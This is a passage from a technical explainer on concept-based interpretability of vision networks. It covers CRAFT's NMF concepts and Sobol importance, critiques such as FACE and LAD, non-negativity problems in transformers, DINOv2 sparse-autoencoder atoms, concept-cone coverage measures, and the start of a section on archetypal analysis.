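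These results support splitting concepts, but they do not show that the split should be made at an earlier layer. A smaller and more uniform group will usually look more coherent however it is obtained. The study did not include the natural control, which would be to factorise the same 10 per cent of crops again at the original layer.

### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

TCAV measures the importance of a concept by the sign of a directional derivative. Fel and colleagues object that neural network gradients are noisy, and that the noise grows the further the chosen layer is from the output. A derivative also describes only the effect of a very small change, so it gives little information about what would happen if the concept disappeared.

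CRAFT instead uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a function's inputs contribute to variation in its output. Take an image with code $z$ and multiply each weight $z_j$ by a random mask $m_j$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the others. The upper part of the network then gives the score

$$Y = h\big((z \circ m)D\big).$$

A mask of 0 removes a concept and a mask of 1 leaves it alone. No mask can make a weight negative, so the altered activation always stays in the cone of the atoms. The total Sobol index of concept $j$ is

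$$S_j^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid m_{\sim j})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $m_{\sim j}$ stands for all the masks except $m_j$. The numerator is the variance that remains when every other mask is fixed, averaged over the values at which one might fix them. It includes the effect of concept $j$ alone and all its interactions with other concepts.

Suppose that the score for a chain saw depends on two concepts, the engine and the blade, as follows:

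$$Y = 2m_1 + 2m_1m_2 .$$

The engine counts by itself, but the blade counts only if the engine is there. For a fixed $m_2$, the score is $2(1+m_2)$ times $m_1$. A uniform mask has variance $1/12$, so the variance of the score is $4(1+m_2)^2/12$, and its average over $m_2$ is $7/9$. For a fixed $m_1$ the variance is $4m_1^2/12$, with an average of $1/9$. The total variance of $Y$ is $31/36$, and therefore

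$$S_1^T = \frac{28}{31} \approx 0.90, \qquad S_2^T = \frac{4}{31} \approx 0.13 .$$

The indices add up to slightly more than 1 because both include the interaction. TCAV could not rank these two concepts. Both derivatives are positive in any image that contains the engine, so both concepts would get a perfect score.

In a real network the formula for $Y$ is unknown, so CRAFT estimates the index by sampling. One can draw pairs of masks that differ only in $m_j$ and estimate the numerator as half the average squared difference between their scores. The samples come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of masks more evenly than independent draws, so fewer evaluations are needed. Each evaluation runs only the upper part of the network.

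The index has no sign. For example, a spaniel-snout atom that lowers the Irish setter score by 3 ranks as high as an atom that raises it by 3. The case against gradients is also weaker at the last layer before a linear classifier. There the score is a sum of terms $m_j z_j (w \cdot d_j)$ plus a bias, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the total index simplifies to

$$S_j^T = \frac{\big(z_j\, w \cdot d_j\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(z_i\, w \cdot d_i\big)^2}.$$

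At this layer, the Sobol index is thus the squared contribution that ICE would calculate directly, divided by the sum of all the squares. *A Holistic Approach*, also by Fel and colleagues, shows that four other scores, two of which use gradients, are theoretically optimal at this layer on three standard measures of faithfulness. Sobol indices are therefore more useful at earlier layers, where concepts interact.

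The CRAFT paper uses deletion and insertion tests to compare the Sobol and TCAV rankings of concepts. Deletion removes concepts from the reconstruction $ZD$ in order of importance and measures how fast the class score falls, while insertion adds them in the same order and measures how fast it rises. On 100,000 random ImageNet images, repeated with five random seeds, the Sobol ranking gave steeper curves than the TCAV ranking. The result also held for atoms from PCA and two other factorisations. This is an advantage over TCAV, but the test is somewhat biased towards Sobol indices because both measure the effect of shrinking or removing concepts.

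### Concept maps

Because CRAFT pools its activations, its codes don't show where a concept is. It recovers the location by computing how the weight $z_j$ would change if the pixels changed. Heat-map methods can then explain $z_j$ instead of a class score.

The difficulty is that $z$ is the solution of an optimisation problem, not the output of an ordinary layer. Multiplying $x$ by a pseudo-inverse of $D$ would give a code that is easy to differentiate, but it would ignore the ban on negative weights. One could also differentiate through every iteration of the solver, at considerable cost. Implicit differentiation uses the conditions that the finished solution must satisfy:

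$$(zD - x)D^\top = u, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad u \ge 0, \qquad z_j u_j = 0 \ \text{ for every } j .$$

The number $u_j$ measures how strongly the constraint holds $z_j$ at zero. Write the equations among these conditions as $F(z,u,x) = 0$. If $x$ changes slightly, $z$ and $u$ must change so that $F$ stays zero, and the implicit function theorem gives their rate of change:

$$\frac{\partial (z,u)}{\partial x} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial (z,u)}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

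Differentiation then continues from the activation to the pixels by the ordinary chain rule. Standard NMF software doesn't return $u$, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

With the same atoms $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the activation $(1.5, 1.5)$ has both weights equal to 0.5. As long as both weights stay positive, the first is $z_1 = (2x_1 - x_2)/3$, with gradient $(2/3, -1/3)$. Increasing the second neuron's activation lowers the first concept's weight because the second atom accounts for that neuron better.

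Grad-CAM, the heat-map method in the paper's main example, multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, sums the results and sets negative values to zero. At the factorised layer, it gives a cell with activation $(2,1)$ a positive value and a cell with activation $(1,2)$ a value of 0. The map for the first concept therefore highlights only the cells that contain that concept.

The activation $(3,0)$ has the code $(1.2, 0)$, so the second concept has zero weight, and $u_2 = 1.8$. A small change in $x$ reduces $u_2$ a little but leaves $z_2$ at zero, so the gradient of $z_2$ is zero and its map is blank. The second neuron would have to rise from 0 to 1.5 before the second concept appeared. CRAFT also works with heat-map methods that cover parts of the image and solve for the code again, which can detect such larger changes.

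Zeros also affect the other concepts' maps. With only the first atom active, $z_1 = (2x_1 + x_2)/5$. Its gradient is $(0.4, 0.2)$, so increasing the second neuron's activation now increases $z_1$. If $z_2$ and $u_2$ are both zero, the activation lies exactly where the second concept switches on. The derivative doesn't exist there because the rate of change depends on the direction of the change.

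### The astronaut and the shovel

Fel and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labels "shovel". An ordinary heat map marks the regions that mattered but doesn't show why they led to that label.

CRAFT explains the label with concepts from the "shovel" class. The two most influential for this photograph were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and what the team call ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. The concept maps place dirt on the ground and ski pants on the astronaut's legs. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers, which were probably absent from its training data, for ski pants.

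The explanation is plausible and would be hard to guess from a heat map. However, CRAFT fitted the dictionary to crops of images that the network labels "shovel", so it can describe the astronaut only with concepts from that class. Even if the network represents space suits in a separate direction, non-negative least squares would assign the trousers to the closest mixture of the 25 atoms and leave the rest in the residual $x - zD$. A small residual would strengthen the explanation, as would a drop in the shovel score after editing the trousers in the photograph.

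### Do the explanations help people?

The team tested whether CRAFT is useful in practice with a benchmark that some of them had developed with Colin. In each of three sessions, participants study five images with a network's predictions and an explanation, then predict the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

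| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heat-map methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with concept maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky task tests whether people can spot a bias in the network. Participants with CRAFT averaged 94 per cent correct, against 62 per cent without explanations. The leaf task asks people to work out how a network classifies leaves that are too difficult for an untrained observer. CRAFT scored highest here too, but only about one percentage point above the best heat maps. Each concept condition had 22 to 32 participants per task. The people without explanations and those who saw heat maps seem to come from the earlier benchmark, which had exactly those conditions, so small differences between the studies mean little.

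In the fox task, which tests understanding of complicated errors, no method beat training without explanations. Participants with CRAFT were right 52 per cent of the time, close to guessing between two answers, while those without explanations reached 60 per cent. Fel and colleagues say only that more work is needed. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis, suggests that heat maps may fail in difficult cases because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there, or because the network's strategy is too unlike human reasoning. CRAFT was an attempt to show what the network detects, so its failure on the fox task suggests that the lack of this information is not the whole problem.

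The task may be part of the reason. A bias can be a single visible cue, such as snow behind a wolf, which people can learn from a few examples. Red foxes and kit foxes have the same parts, so knowing that the network uses ears and fur doesn't help people predict which species it will choose. CRAFT also fits the two classes separately, and its objective has no term for the differences between them.

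### Classes, crops and the number of atoms

Fitting one class at a time also makes it hard to compare classes. At 25 atoms per class, the 1,000 ImageNet classes produce 25,000 atoms in a ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional activation space. Many of these may be near-copies, such as atoms for grass behind cows and grass behind golfers, but CRAFT does not link them.

The crop size limits which concepts can appear. An object larger than the crop never appears whole, and pooling mixes an object much smaller than the crop with its surroundings. The user chooses both the crop size and the number of atoms. *Cluster Paths* (2025) set them with a small search, using only internal measures of quality, before applying CRAFT to a classifier of hair types. For the class "bald", the top concepts were yellow walls and dark backgrounds rather than heads, a kind of shortcut that CRAFT is good at exposing.

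*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) uses CRAFT's factorisation of image patches to build a classifier that operates on a graph of concepts. It tries every number of atoms from 6 to 16 and scores each by how strongly the resulting concepts belong to a single class, with a penalty if some classes get too few concepts. This avoids choosing the number by hand, but it discourages concepts that several classes share.

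Fel and colleagues also warn that a class needs enough images. They saw little variation between runs, although NMF's solution need not be unique.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses the official CRAFT code to study networks with some connections removed. Sobol indices also work for outputs other than class scores, and Roberts et al. (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, discuss using them with NMF concepts to explain a network's uncertainty.

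### Reconstructions that change the prediction

The most direct criticism of CRAFT is that NMF minimises the error in the activations without checking whether the upper part of the network gives the same prediction for $ZD$ as for $A$. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, point out that a small error can change the prediction a great deal if it lies in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. When they replaced a ResNet-34's activations for correctly classified images with CRAFT's reconstructions, only 40 per cent of the images in the class "train" kept the right label.

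Their method, FACE, therefore adds a penalty to the objective:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \tfrac12\|A - ZD\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(ZD)\big).$$

Here $h$ gives the scores of all classes, which are converted to probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Even a very small $\lambda$ improved the deletion and insertion scores, but a large $\lambda$ made them worse on two of the three datasets. Both scores rose sharply up to 25 atoms and then levelled off, which gives some support to CRAFT's usual number of atoms.

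FACE can also change which concept ranks as most important. For a classifier of hair colour, CRAFT's top concept for "grey hair" was the hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network really relies on the face. The evidence is thin because the two methods had similar deletion scores on that dataset (0.60 and 0.64). The team also acknowledge that they did not test FACE with human participants, so the penalty might make concepts harder to understand.

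In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem, that CRAFT's concepts have no names. Their method, LAD, names the concepts first. A language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears", for a class, and CLIP scores how well each phrase matches each region of an image. LAD uses these scores as a fixed $Z$ and learns only $D$. They compared four methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. Higher is better in every column, including deletion, where a high score means accuracy falls quickly.

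| Method | Images that keep their predicted label | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |

CRAFT kept 97.6 per cent of the predictions, so the failure on trains was far from typical. It also did much better than ICE on deletion, although both use plain NMF. FACE and LAD improved on CRAFT, but Bhusal worked on both, so they are not fully independent. LAD's names can be misleading, because a phrase describes where CLIP found a match, and the atom learned from those regions may respond to something else that usually occurs there.

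### CRAFT and transformers

Nearly all this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Bhusal and colleagues state that FACE suits only these networks and is not straightforward to apply to vision transformers. Akash and colleagues report their main results on two ResNets and a DenseNet, all convolutional, and include a vision transformer only in a supplementary case study. Two of CRAFT's authors also worked on COCKATIEL (2023), a concept-based method for text classifiers. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) cites both methods.

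Masking codes and drawing concept maps would work much the same in a transformer, but NMF can't be applied directly because the residual stream has negative entries. *SCoCCA* (2026), which decomposes image embeddings, handles this in its NMF baseline with a shift that it describes as common. It finds the most negative entry in the whole data matrix, $-t$, and adds $t$ to every entry. NMF then runs, but the cone it finds has its tip at $(-t, \dots, -t)$ instead of the origin, and one extreme value in one image can move it. The shift also removes almost all the zeros that help NMF find parts, since only the most negative entry becomes zero.

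## Cones when activations can be negative

Vision transformer activations include both positive and negative values at almost every point where a researcher might record them, so the argument from ReLU layers does not apply. Codes can still be non-negative if the atoms can have negative entries. But constraining only the codes excludes much less than constraining both, and with a large dictionary it may exclude nothing unless one also limits how many atoms are active at once.

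### Where the negative entries come from

The feed-forward networks of most vision transformers use a GELU instead of a ReLU. A GELU multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For large inputs it behaves like a ReLU, but for negative inputs its output is slightly negative, with a minimum of about $-0.17$ near $t = -0.75$. Some convolutional networks also produce negative activations. EfficientNetV2, one of the three networks in the 2023 comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF, uses a similar function with a minimum of about $-0.28$.

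Such small negative values would be manageable. However, the feed-forward network then multiplies the GELU's outputs by a matrix with entries of both signs and adds the result to the residual stream. The attention heads also add vectors of both signs. Before each of these steps the transformer applies LayerNorm, which subtracts from a token the average of its own entries and divides by their standard deviation. The entries then sum to zero, so at least one is negative unless they were all equal. (A learned scale and offset for each entry follow, but they have no reason to remove the negative values.)

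LayerNorm also makes an activation's length less informative. Tripling a token triples both its mean and its standard deviation, so the normalised token stays the same and the next layer receives only the relative sizes of its components. In a ReLU network without biases, a longer activation meant a picture with more contrast, but in a transformer a weight of 2 on "wheel" means little except in comparison with the other weights in the same token.

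### Shifting, clipping and splitting

The simplest way to use NMF anyway is to change the data. Suppose one entry of an activation is $-1$ for a person on the left, $1$ for a person on the right and $0$ if nobody is there. Three common tricks make it non-negative:

| Original value | Shifted up by 1 | Clipped at zero | Split into two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (person on the left) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
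| 0 (nobody) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 (person on the right) | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Shifting the activations keeps all the information but moves the zero point. A person on the left is now represented as the absence of a feature, and an empty scene as a moderate amount of it. This matters for a cone because the weights measure distance from the tip. If the weights had to sum to one, the shift would not matter, because adding the same vector $s$ to every activation and every atom would leave the codes unchanged: $\sum_j z_j(d_j + s) = x + s$.

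Clipping keeps the zero point but gives a person on the left the same value as nobody at all. Splitting preserves both the zero point and this distinction, but it doubles the number of columns, and concepts that add up in the network can fail to add up in the split data. For example, the atoms $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ add up to $(2,0)$. After splitting, with the positive parts first, the atoms become $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$, whose sum is $(2,1,0,1)$, while the activation $(2,0)$ becomes $(2,0,0,0)$.

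### Semi-NMF and convex NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan (2010), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, leave the data alone and relax the constraints. Their semi-NMF requires $Z \ge 0$ but lets $A$ and $D$ have entries of any sign. They motivate it as a softer form of k-means, in which the centres can lie anywhere and each activation may use several of them. With $Z$ fixed, the best $D$ comes from ordinary least squares. With $D$ fixed, the update for $Z$ is

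$$Z \leftarrow Z \circ \sqrt{\frac{[AD^\top]^+ + Z[DD^\top]^-}{[AD^\top]^- + Z[DD^\top]^+}},$$

where $[M]^+$ keeps the positive entries of $M$, $[M]^-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones, and both put zeros elsewhere. As in Lee and Seung's rules, every factor is non-negative, so the codes stay non-negative.

The sign constraint in semi-NMF costs at most one atom. Take any factorisation with $c$ atoms and weights $w_j$ of both signs, and add the atom $d_{c+1} = -(d_1 + \dots + d_c)$. For an activation whose most negative weight is $-t$,

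$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} w_j d_j = \sum_{j=1}^{c} (w_j + t)\,d_j + t\,d_{c+1},$$

and no weight on the right is negative. Semi-NMF with $c+1$ atoms therefore fits any data at least as well as an unconstrained factorisation with $c$ atoms. The extra atom means roughly "less of everything", which is hard to point to in a picture. So a good semi-NMF fit is almost no evidence that activations are conic.

Convex NMF, from the same paper, restores some of the restriction on the atoms. It requires $D = WA$ with $W \ge 0$, so each atom is a non-negative mixture of real activations. Rescaling an atom so that its weights sum to one places it in the convex hull of the data. The cone of the atoms therefore lies inside the cone that the activations generate. This containment removes one source of ambiguity in semi-NMF, where a wider cone can always replace a narrower one. Convex NMF can fit no better than semi-NMF,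 because it solves the same problem with a smaller set of allowed atoms.

Like semi-NMF, a sparse autoencoder has non-negative codes and signed atoms, but it uses a large dictionary and limits the number of active atoms. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues also kept the atoms in the convex hull of the activations, as in convex NMF.

### Training for non-negative features

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) changes the network instead of the factorisation. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar features to different pictures, measuring similarity by dot product. Rotating all the features together leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ work as well as $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, so nothing in training makes a concept match a coordinate.

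Wang and colleagues make the final features non-negative, for instance with a ReLU, which rules out the rotated pair because it has a negative entry. They show that for one form of the contrastive loss, training then amounts to NMF of a matrix that records how often two altered images come from the same original. Under further assumptions, the features are unique apart from trivial changes such as their order. They report that these features are sparser and better separated than ordinary contrastive features, and give better classification. But the method constrains only the output, so a transformer trained this way can still have negative values in its residual stream, and the method doesn't help with models already trained without it.

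### When the cone is the whole space

The cone of a vector $d$ and its opposite $-d$ is a line. The cone of three vectors can fill the plane. For example, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ add up to zero, so the opposite of each is the sum of the other two. In $p$ dimensions, $p+1$ atoms are enough to fill the space, so 769 are enough for the tokens of DINOv2.

The cone is the entire space exactly when zero lies strictly inside the convex hull of the atoms. If zero does lie strictly inside, then for any vector $x$ and a small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, the point $\varepsilon x$ is also in the hull, so it is a mixture of atoms. Dividing the weights by $\varepsilon$ gives a non-negative code for $x$. Conversely, if the cone is not the whole space, there is a direction $w$ with $w \cdot d_j \ge 0$ for every atom. All the atoms then lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so zero is not strictly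 inside their hull. Linear programming software can check whether such a $w$ exists for any given dictionary.

In 768 dimensions, random atoms have an even chance of surrounding the origin when there are twice as many atoms as dimensions, and are almost certain to surround it when there are four times as many. The DINOv2 dictionary has about 42 times as many. Trained atoms aren't random, and they could all lie on one side of the origin if the activations shared a large common component. But if they do surround the origin, the rule $Z \ge 0$ alone permits every possible activation, including the opposite of every atom.

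The limit on active atoms still excludes almost all of the 768-dimensional space. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{31}$ ways to choose 8 atoms out of 32,000, but each choice gives a cone of at most eight dimensions, so even together these cones have zero volume. (Eight is an average, because this SAE selects active atoms across whole batches.) The sign rule adds a further restriction. With weights of either sign, eight atoms would generate an eight-dimensional subspace made up of $2^8 = 256$ cones, one for each pattern of signs. Non-negative codes allow only one of these cones, unless the dictionary also contains the opposite atoms.

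By a rough calculation, the best eight of 32,000 random atoms would recover only about 14 per cent of the squared length of a random vector in 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues' SAE recovers more than 88 per cent of the variance in real tokens. The comparison favours the SAE, because tokens vary mostly in a limited number of directions and training adapts the atoms to them. Sparse reconstruction is still a demanding test, whereas every vector may belong to the full cone.

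### Opposite atoms in DINOv2

The DINOv2 dictionary contains a few pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. Fel and colleagues give the examples of white versus black shirts, a person on the left versus the right, and vertical versus horizontal lines. They suggest that the model encodes each pair on a single axis, with the sign indicating which of the two concepts is present.

Such pairs conflict with the near-orthogonality condition of the linear representation hypothesis. Opposite vectors overlap by nearly 1 in absolute value, whereas no two vectors overlapped by more than 0.066 when Fel and colleagues numerically arranged 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions to make overlaps as small as they could. But the conflict may come from the SAE, because its non-negative codes need two atoms for every two-way concept.

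The pairs are harder to fit into the conic picture. A cone is supposed to describe amounts that add up and never cancel, but equal amounts of $d$ and $-d$ cancel completely. An image patch of a tiled wall has both vertical and horizontal lines. If the atoms for these were exactly opposite, a code with weight 1 on each would rebuild the same activation as one with weight 0 on each, so the network could not use this axis to tell a grid from a blank wall. The atoms are only nearly opposite, so a small difference remains, and other atoms may represent grids. White and black shirts fit a signed axis better, because one patch of cloth is seldom both.

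### "Elsewhere" concepts

DINOv2 also appears to represent some absences with positive weights. Fel and colleagues measured which atoms contribute most to ImageNet classification. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the top three usually included an atom that is active across much of the image but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. These atoms switch off when the animal is removed from the picture, so they do not simply detect background.

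To find which pixels the atom depends on, the team ran the model 8,000 times for each explanation, hiding different random parts of the image. They scored each pixel by the atom's average activation over the runs in which that pixel was visible. The highest scores were on the animal, even though the atom was active on the tokens around it. This is possible in a transformer because attention carries information from the animal's tokens to the others. An ordinary heat map of the atom would highlight the grass around a rabbit, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the classifier relies on grass.

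Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as "not the object, but the object exists". In a signed code, "no rabbit in this patch" could be a negative weight on a rabbit atom. Here the absence has its own atom with a positive weight, so $Z \ge 0$ holds even though the concept is partly a negation. In the conference version, they are more cautious and mention that the atoms may simply be class evidence that the model spreads over other tokens.

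A sparse code could produce this pattern even if the network represents no negation. Suppose that every token in a rabbit picture contains a vector $g$ for "there is a rabbit in this image", and that tokens on the rabbit also contain a vector $r$ for "this is rabbit". A token on the rabbit needs two atoms if the dictionary contains $g$ and $r$, but only one if it contains $g$ and $g + r$. A limit on active atoms therefore favours the second dictionary, in which $g$ is active everywhere except on the rabbit. This activation also disappears when the rabbit is removed and depends on the rabbit's pixels, so the masking experiment cannot distinguish it from a learned negation.

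The high ranking of these concepts also needs careful interpretation. The importance score multiplies an atom's average activation over tokens by how strongly the atom points towards the class, so an atom active on 200 of 256 patches can score highly even if its effect in each is weak. Such an atom matters to this classifier, which averages the patches, but it isn't necessarily the clearest sign of a rabbit in any single patch.

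### Concept cones as a yardstick

If the cone can fill the space, finding a concept inside it may not be informative. Rocchi and colleagues centre their evaluation on whether a cone contains a concept. They call the cone of a dictionary's atoms its concept cone, and they call a direction recoverable if it lies in that cone. They test whether the concept cone of a sparse autoencoder contains the directions of a concept bottleneck model, a supervised classifier that scores human-named concepts before predicting a class.

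Rocchi and colleagues argue that SAEs and bottleneck models both learn a cone, because the bottleneck's scores lie between 0 and 1 and so are never negative. An SAE's reconstructions do lie in a cone (apart from any offset), but a bottleneck model only passes its scores to the classifier and never adds up its concept directions. Their proof treats such a sum as the classifier's input, but their formula for the model does not contain one.

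To test containment, they look for the combination of atoms closest to each human-named direction $v$:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \|v - \alpha D\|^2 + \lambda \|\alpha\|_1 .$$

The last term penalises the sum of the weights, which favours combinations of few atoms. Three of the measures come from this fit, and the others compare the two models in other ways.

| Measure | What it computes | Depends on the cone |
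|---|---|---|
| Residual | distance from $v$ to the best combination, divided by the length of $v$ | yes |
| Sparsity of recovery | number of atoms in that combination | yes |
| Coverage | share of the directions' total squared length that the combinations recover | yes |
| Geometric alignment | each atom's largest absolute correlation with any human-named direction, averaged over atoms | no |
| Activation alignment | the same for the codes, across images | no |
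| $R^2$ | how well a linear regression predicts the concept scores from the SAE's codes | no |
| Match entropy | how evenly the atoms' best matches spread over the human concepts | no |
| F1 | agreement between an image's strongest concepts and the best matches of its strongest atoms | no |

The experiments use ResNet-50, a standard vision transformer (ViT) and DINOv2. The bottleneck models have 168 human-annotated concepts for the bird dataset CUB and 3,545 concepts from an automatic annotation system for ImageNet. In both transformers, the SAE works on the cls token only. The main check compares trained SAEs with untrained ones that have random atoms, usually with twice as many atoms as dimensions. Each cell gives the CUB value for the trained SAE first, then for the untrained one.

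| Network | Coverage | Geometric alignment | $R^2$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.66 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.22 / 0.24 |
| ViT | 0.26 / 0.67 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| DINOv2 | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

Random atoms had higher coverage than the trained SAE here and on ImageNet, as the earlier results for ResNet-50 and DINOv2 suggested. Only geometric alignment and $R^2$ favoured the trained SAE in all six comparisons, and neither tests the cone, because neither requires non-negative weights. Geometric alignment ignores signs, so an atom that points exactly away from a concept counts as a perfect match, and the regression behind $R^2$ can use negative weights. The measures are also somewhat unstable. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, two tables with nominally the same settings give an $R^2$ of 0.41 and 0.77.

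Rocchi and colleagues give a proof that random atoms must do at least as well on coverage as trained atoms if their cone contains the trained atoms' cone. They tested for containment by fitting each set of atoms with the other. The random cones had a coverage of 0.51 to 0.63 for the trained atoms, and the trained cones had a coverage of 0.10 to 0.45 for the random atoms. The asymmetry is clear, but full containment would allow a coverage of 1. The penalty on the weights may explain part of the shortfall, because it shrinks the fitted combination even when an exact one exists.

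### The "sweet spot"

The paper recommends an intermediate dictionary size and an intermediate number of active atoms. For dictionary size it places the best compromise at about three times the number of dimensions, and says that coverage levels off beyond this. Its table of results covers factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. On ImageNet, coverage was as follows:

| Network | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
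| ResNet-50 | 0.034 | 0.167 | 0.713 | 0.937 |
| ViT | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.763 |
| DINOv2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.702 |

For both transformers, almost the entire rise comes after ×4, so these numbers don't support a sweet spot at ×3.

The other recommendation is to have roughly 1 to 5 per cent of the atoms active, assuming the paper's range is in fractions (the per cent sign printed with it does not fit the tables). For DINOv2 on ImageNet with 3,072 atoms, that is about 30 to 150 active atoms, far more than the eight in Fel and colleagues' SAE. Going from 0.12 to 5 per cent raised coverage from 0.01 to 0.89 but lowered geometric alignment from 0.18 to 0.07. In the tables, F1 fell on CUB for all three networks and barely changed on ImageNet as more atoms were active, contrary to the claim in the text that it improves substantially.

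Random atoms also produce high coverage with low geometric alignment. An untrained DINOv2 dictionary on ImageNet, with half as many atoms, had a coverage of 0.75 and an alignment of 0.08. By these two measures, the recommended settings make the trained dictionary more like a random one, so coverage is not a reason to prefer them. $R^2$ stays at about 0.80, well above the random level, so the codes remain informative.

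### Does containment mean anything?

If a cone fills the space, it contains every human concept, but also the opposite of every concept and every random direction, so containment is uninformative. The cones of the small trained dictionaries don't seem to fill the space. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the trained cones at ×2 and ×4 recovered at most 5 per cent of the squared length of the concept directions. On CUB they recovered between 14 and 38 per cent, but random atoms at ×2 recovered about three quarters on both datasets under a similar penalty. Trained cones can therefore be narrow, at least in the directions that a bottleneck model uses. At ×8, coverage is so high that it may reflect the size of the dictionary more than its concepts.

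Coverage is more informative when the cone stays the same and the directions vary. Rocchi and colleagues ran one such control, with a trained ResNet-50 SAE on CUB and an untrained bottleneck model. Coverage was 0.25 for the real concept directions and 0.10 for the random ones. The trained cone thus covers directions that mean something to people better than random ones, although it misses most of their length. This control is worth repeating for the larger dictionaries, where the difference should vanish if the cone has filled the space.

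Counting the atoms in each combination could also rescue the test. In a filled space of 768 dimensions, every direction is a non-negative combination of at most 768 atoms, by Carathéodory's theorem. Reaching "red beak" with 700 atoms is trivial, but reaching it with five would be a real finding. Rocchi and colleagues expect recovery to be sparse and define the count for this purpose, but their tables do not report it. (The column called "sparsity" gives the share of atoms that are inactive on an image.)

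Even with numbers, the count would need a fixed level of error, because a strong enough penalty gives a combination of zero atoms, which is as sparse as possible but recovers nothing. A fair comparison would fix the coverage, say at 0.8, and count how many atoms trained and random dictionaries of the same size need to reach it, for both human concepts and random directions. For the small DINOv2 dictionaries, the trained cone may never reach 0.8, and the comparison would then have to rely on the residual alone. For a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, the concepts may well all lie inside the cone, so the count would be more useful than the residual.

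## Convex hulls: archetypal analysis and archetypal sparse autoencoders

A convex hull can't fill the space, however many atoms generate it, because non-negative weights that add up to one keep every mixture between the atoms. Archetypal analysis constrains the codes this way and also requires each atom to be a convex combination of data points. The archetypal sparse autoencoder, the method behind the DINOv2 dictionary, keeps only the constraint on the atoms, so its codes remain conic, meaning they are non-negative but don't have to add up to one.

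### Archetypal analysis

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994. Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, trace the idea to a project on ozone in the lower atmosphere. Simulating one day of the chemistry often took a day of computing, so the researchers needed a few days that could stand for the rest. Cutler and Breiman's method looks for extreme cases instead of averages. Every activation should be a mixture of $c$ archetypes, and every archetype should be a mixture of activations:

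$$\min_{Z,\,W} \|A - ZD\|_F^2, \qquad D = WA,$$

where $Z$ and $W$ have no negative entries and each of their rows adds up to 1. The matrix $W$ has one row per archetype and one column per activation.

The constraint on $Z$ places the reconstructions in the convex hull of the archetypes, and the constraint on $W$ places the archetypes in the convex hull of the data. Without the second constraint, any triangle enclosing a two-dimensional cloud of points would fit it perfectly, however large the triangle, so its corners would be meaningless. If the activations are non-negative, the archetypes are too, as *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (2014) points out.

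The best single archetype is the average activation. If there is more than one archetype but fewer than the number of corners on the data's convex hull, some best solution always has every archetype on the hull's boundary. One archetype per corner brings the error to zero. *Archetypal analysis of galaxy spectra* illustrates this with points whose hull is a hexagon. Three archetypes form a triangle inside it, and six reconstruct every point exactly. For pictures of the handwritten digit 9, Alcacer and colleagues describe three archetypes as narrow and straight, narrow and sloped, and wide and straight.

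### A triangle of archetypes

Like most NMF algorithms, Cutler and Breiman's updates the two matrices in turn, and its result can depend on the starting point. It codes each activation as the nearest point in the archetypes' convex hull. It then keeps those codes fixed and moves the archetypes within the data's convex hull to reduce the error, and repeats both steps.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for wheels and one for leaves, and four image crops produce the activations $(0,0)$ for empty sky, $(4,0)$ for a wheel, $(0,4)$ for a leaf and $(1,1)$ for a faint mixture of the two. The three archetypes start at the sky, the wheel and the mixture.

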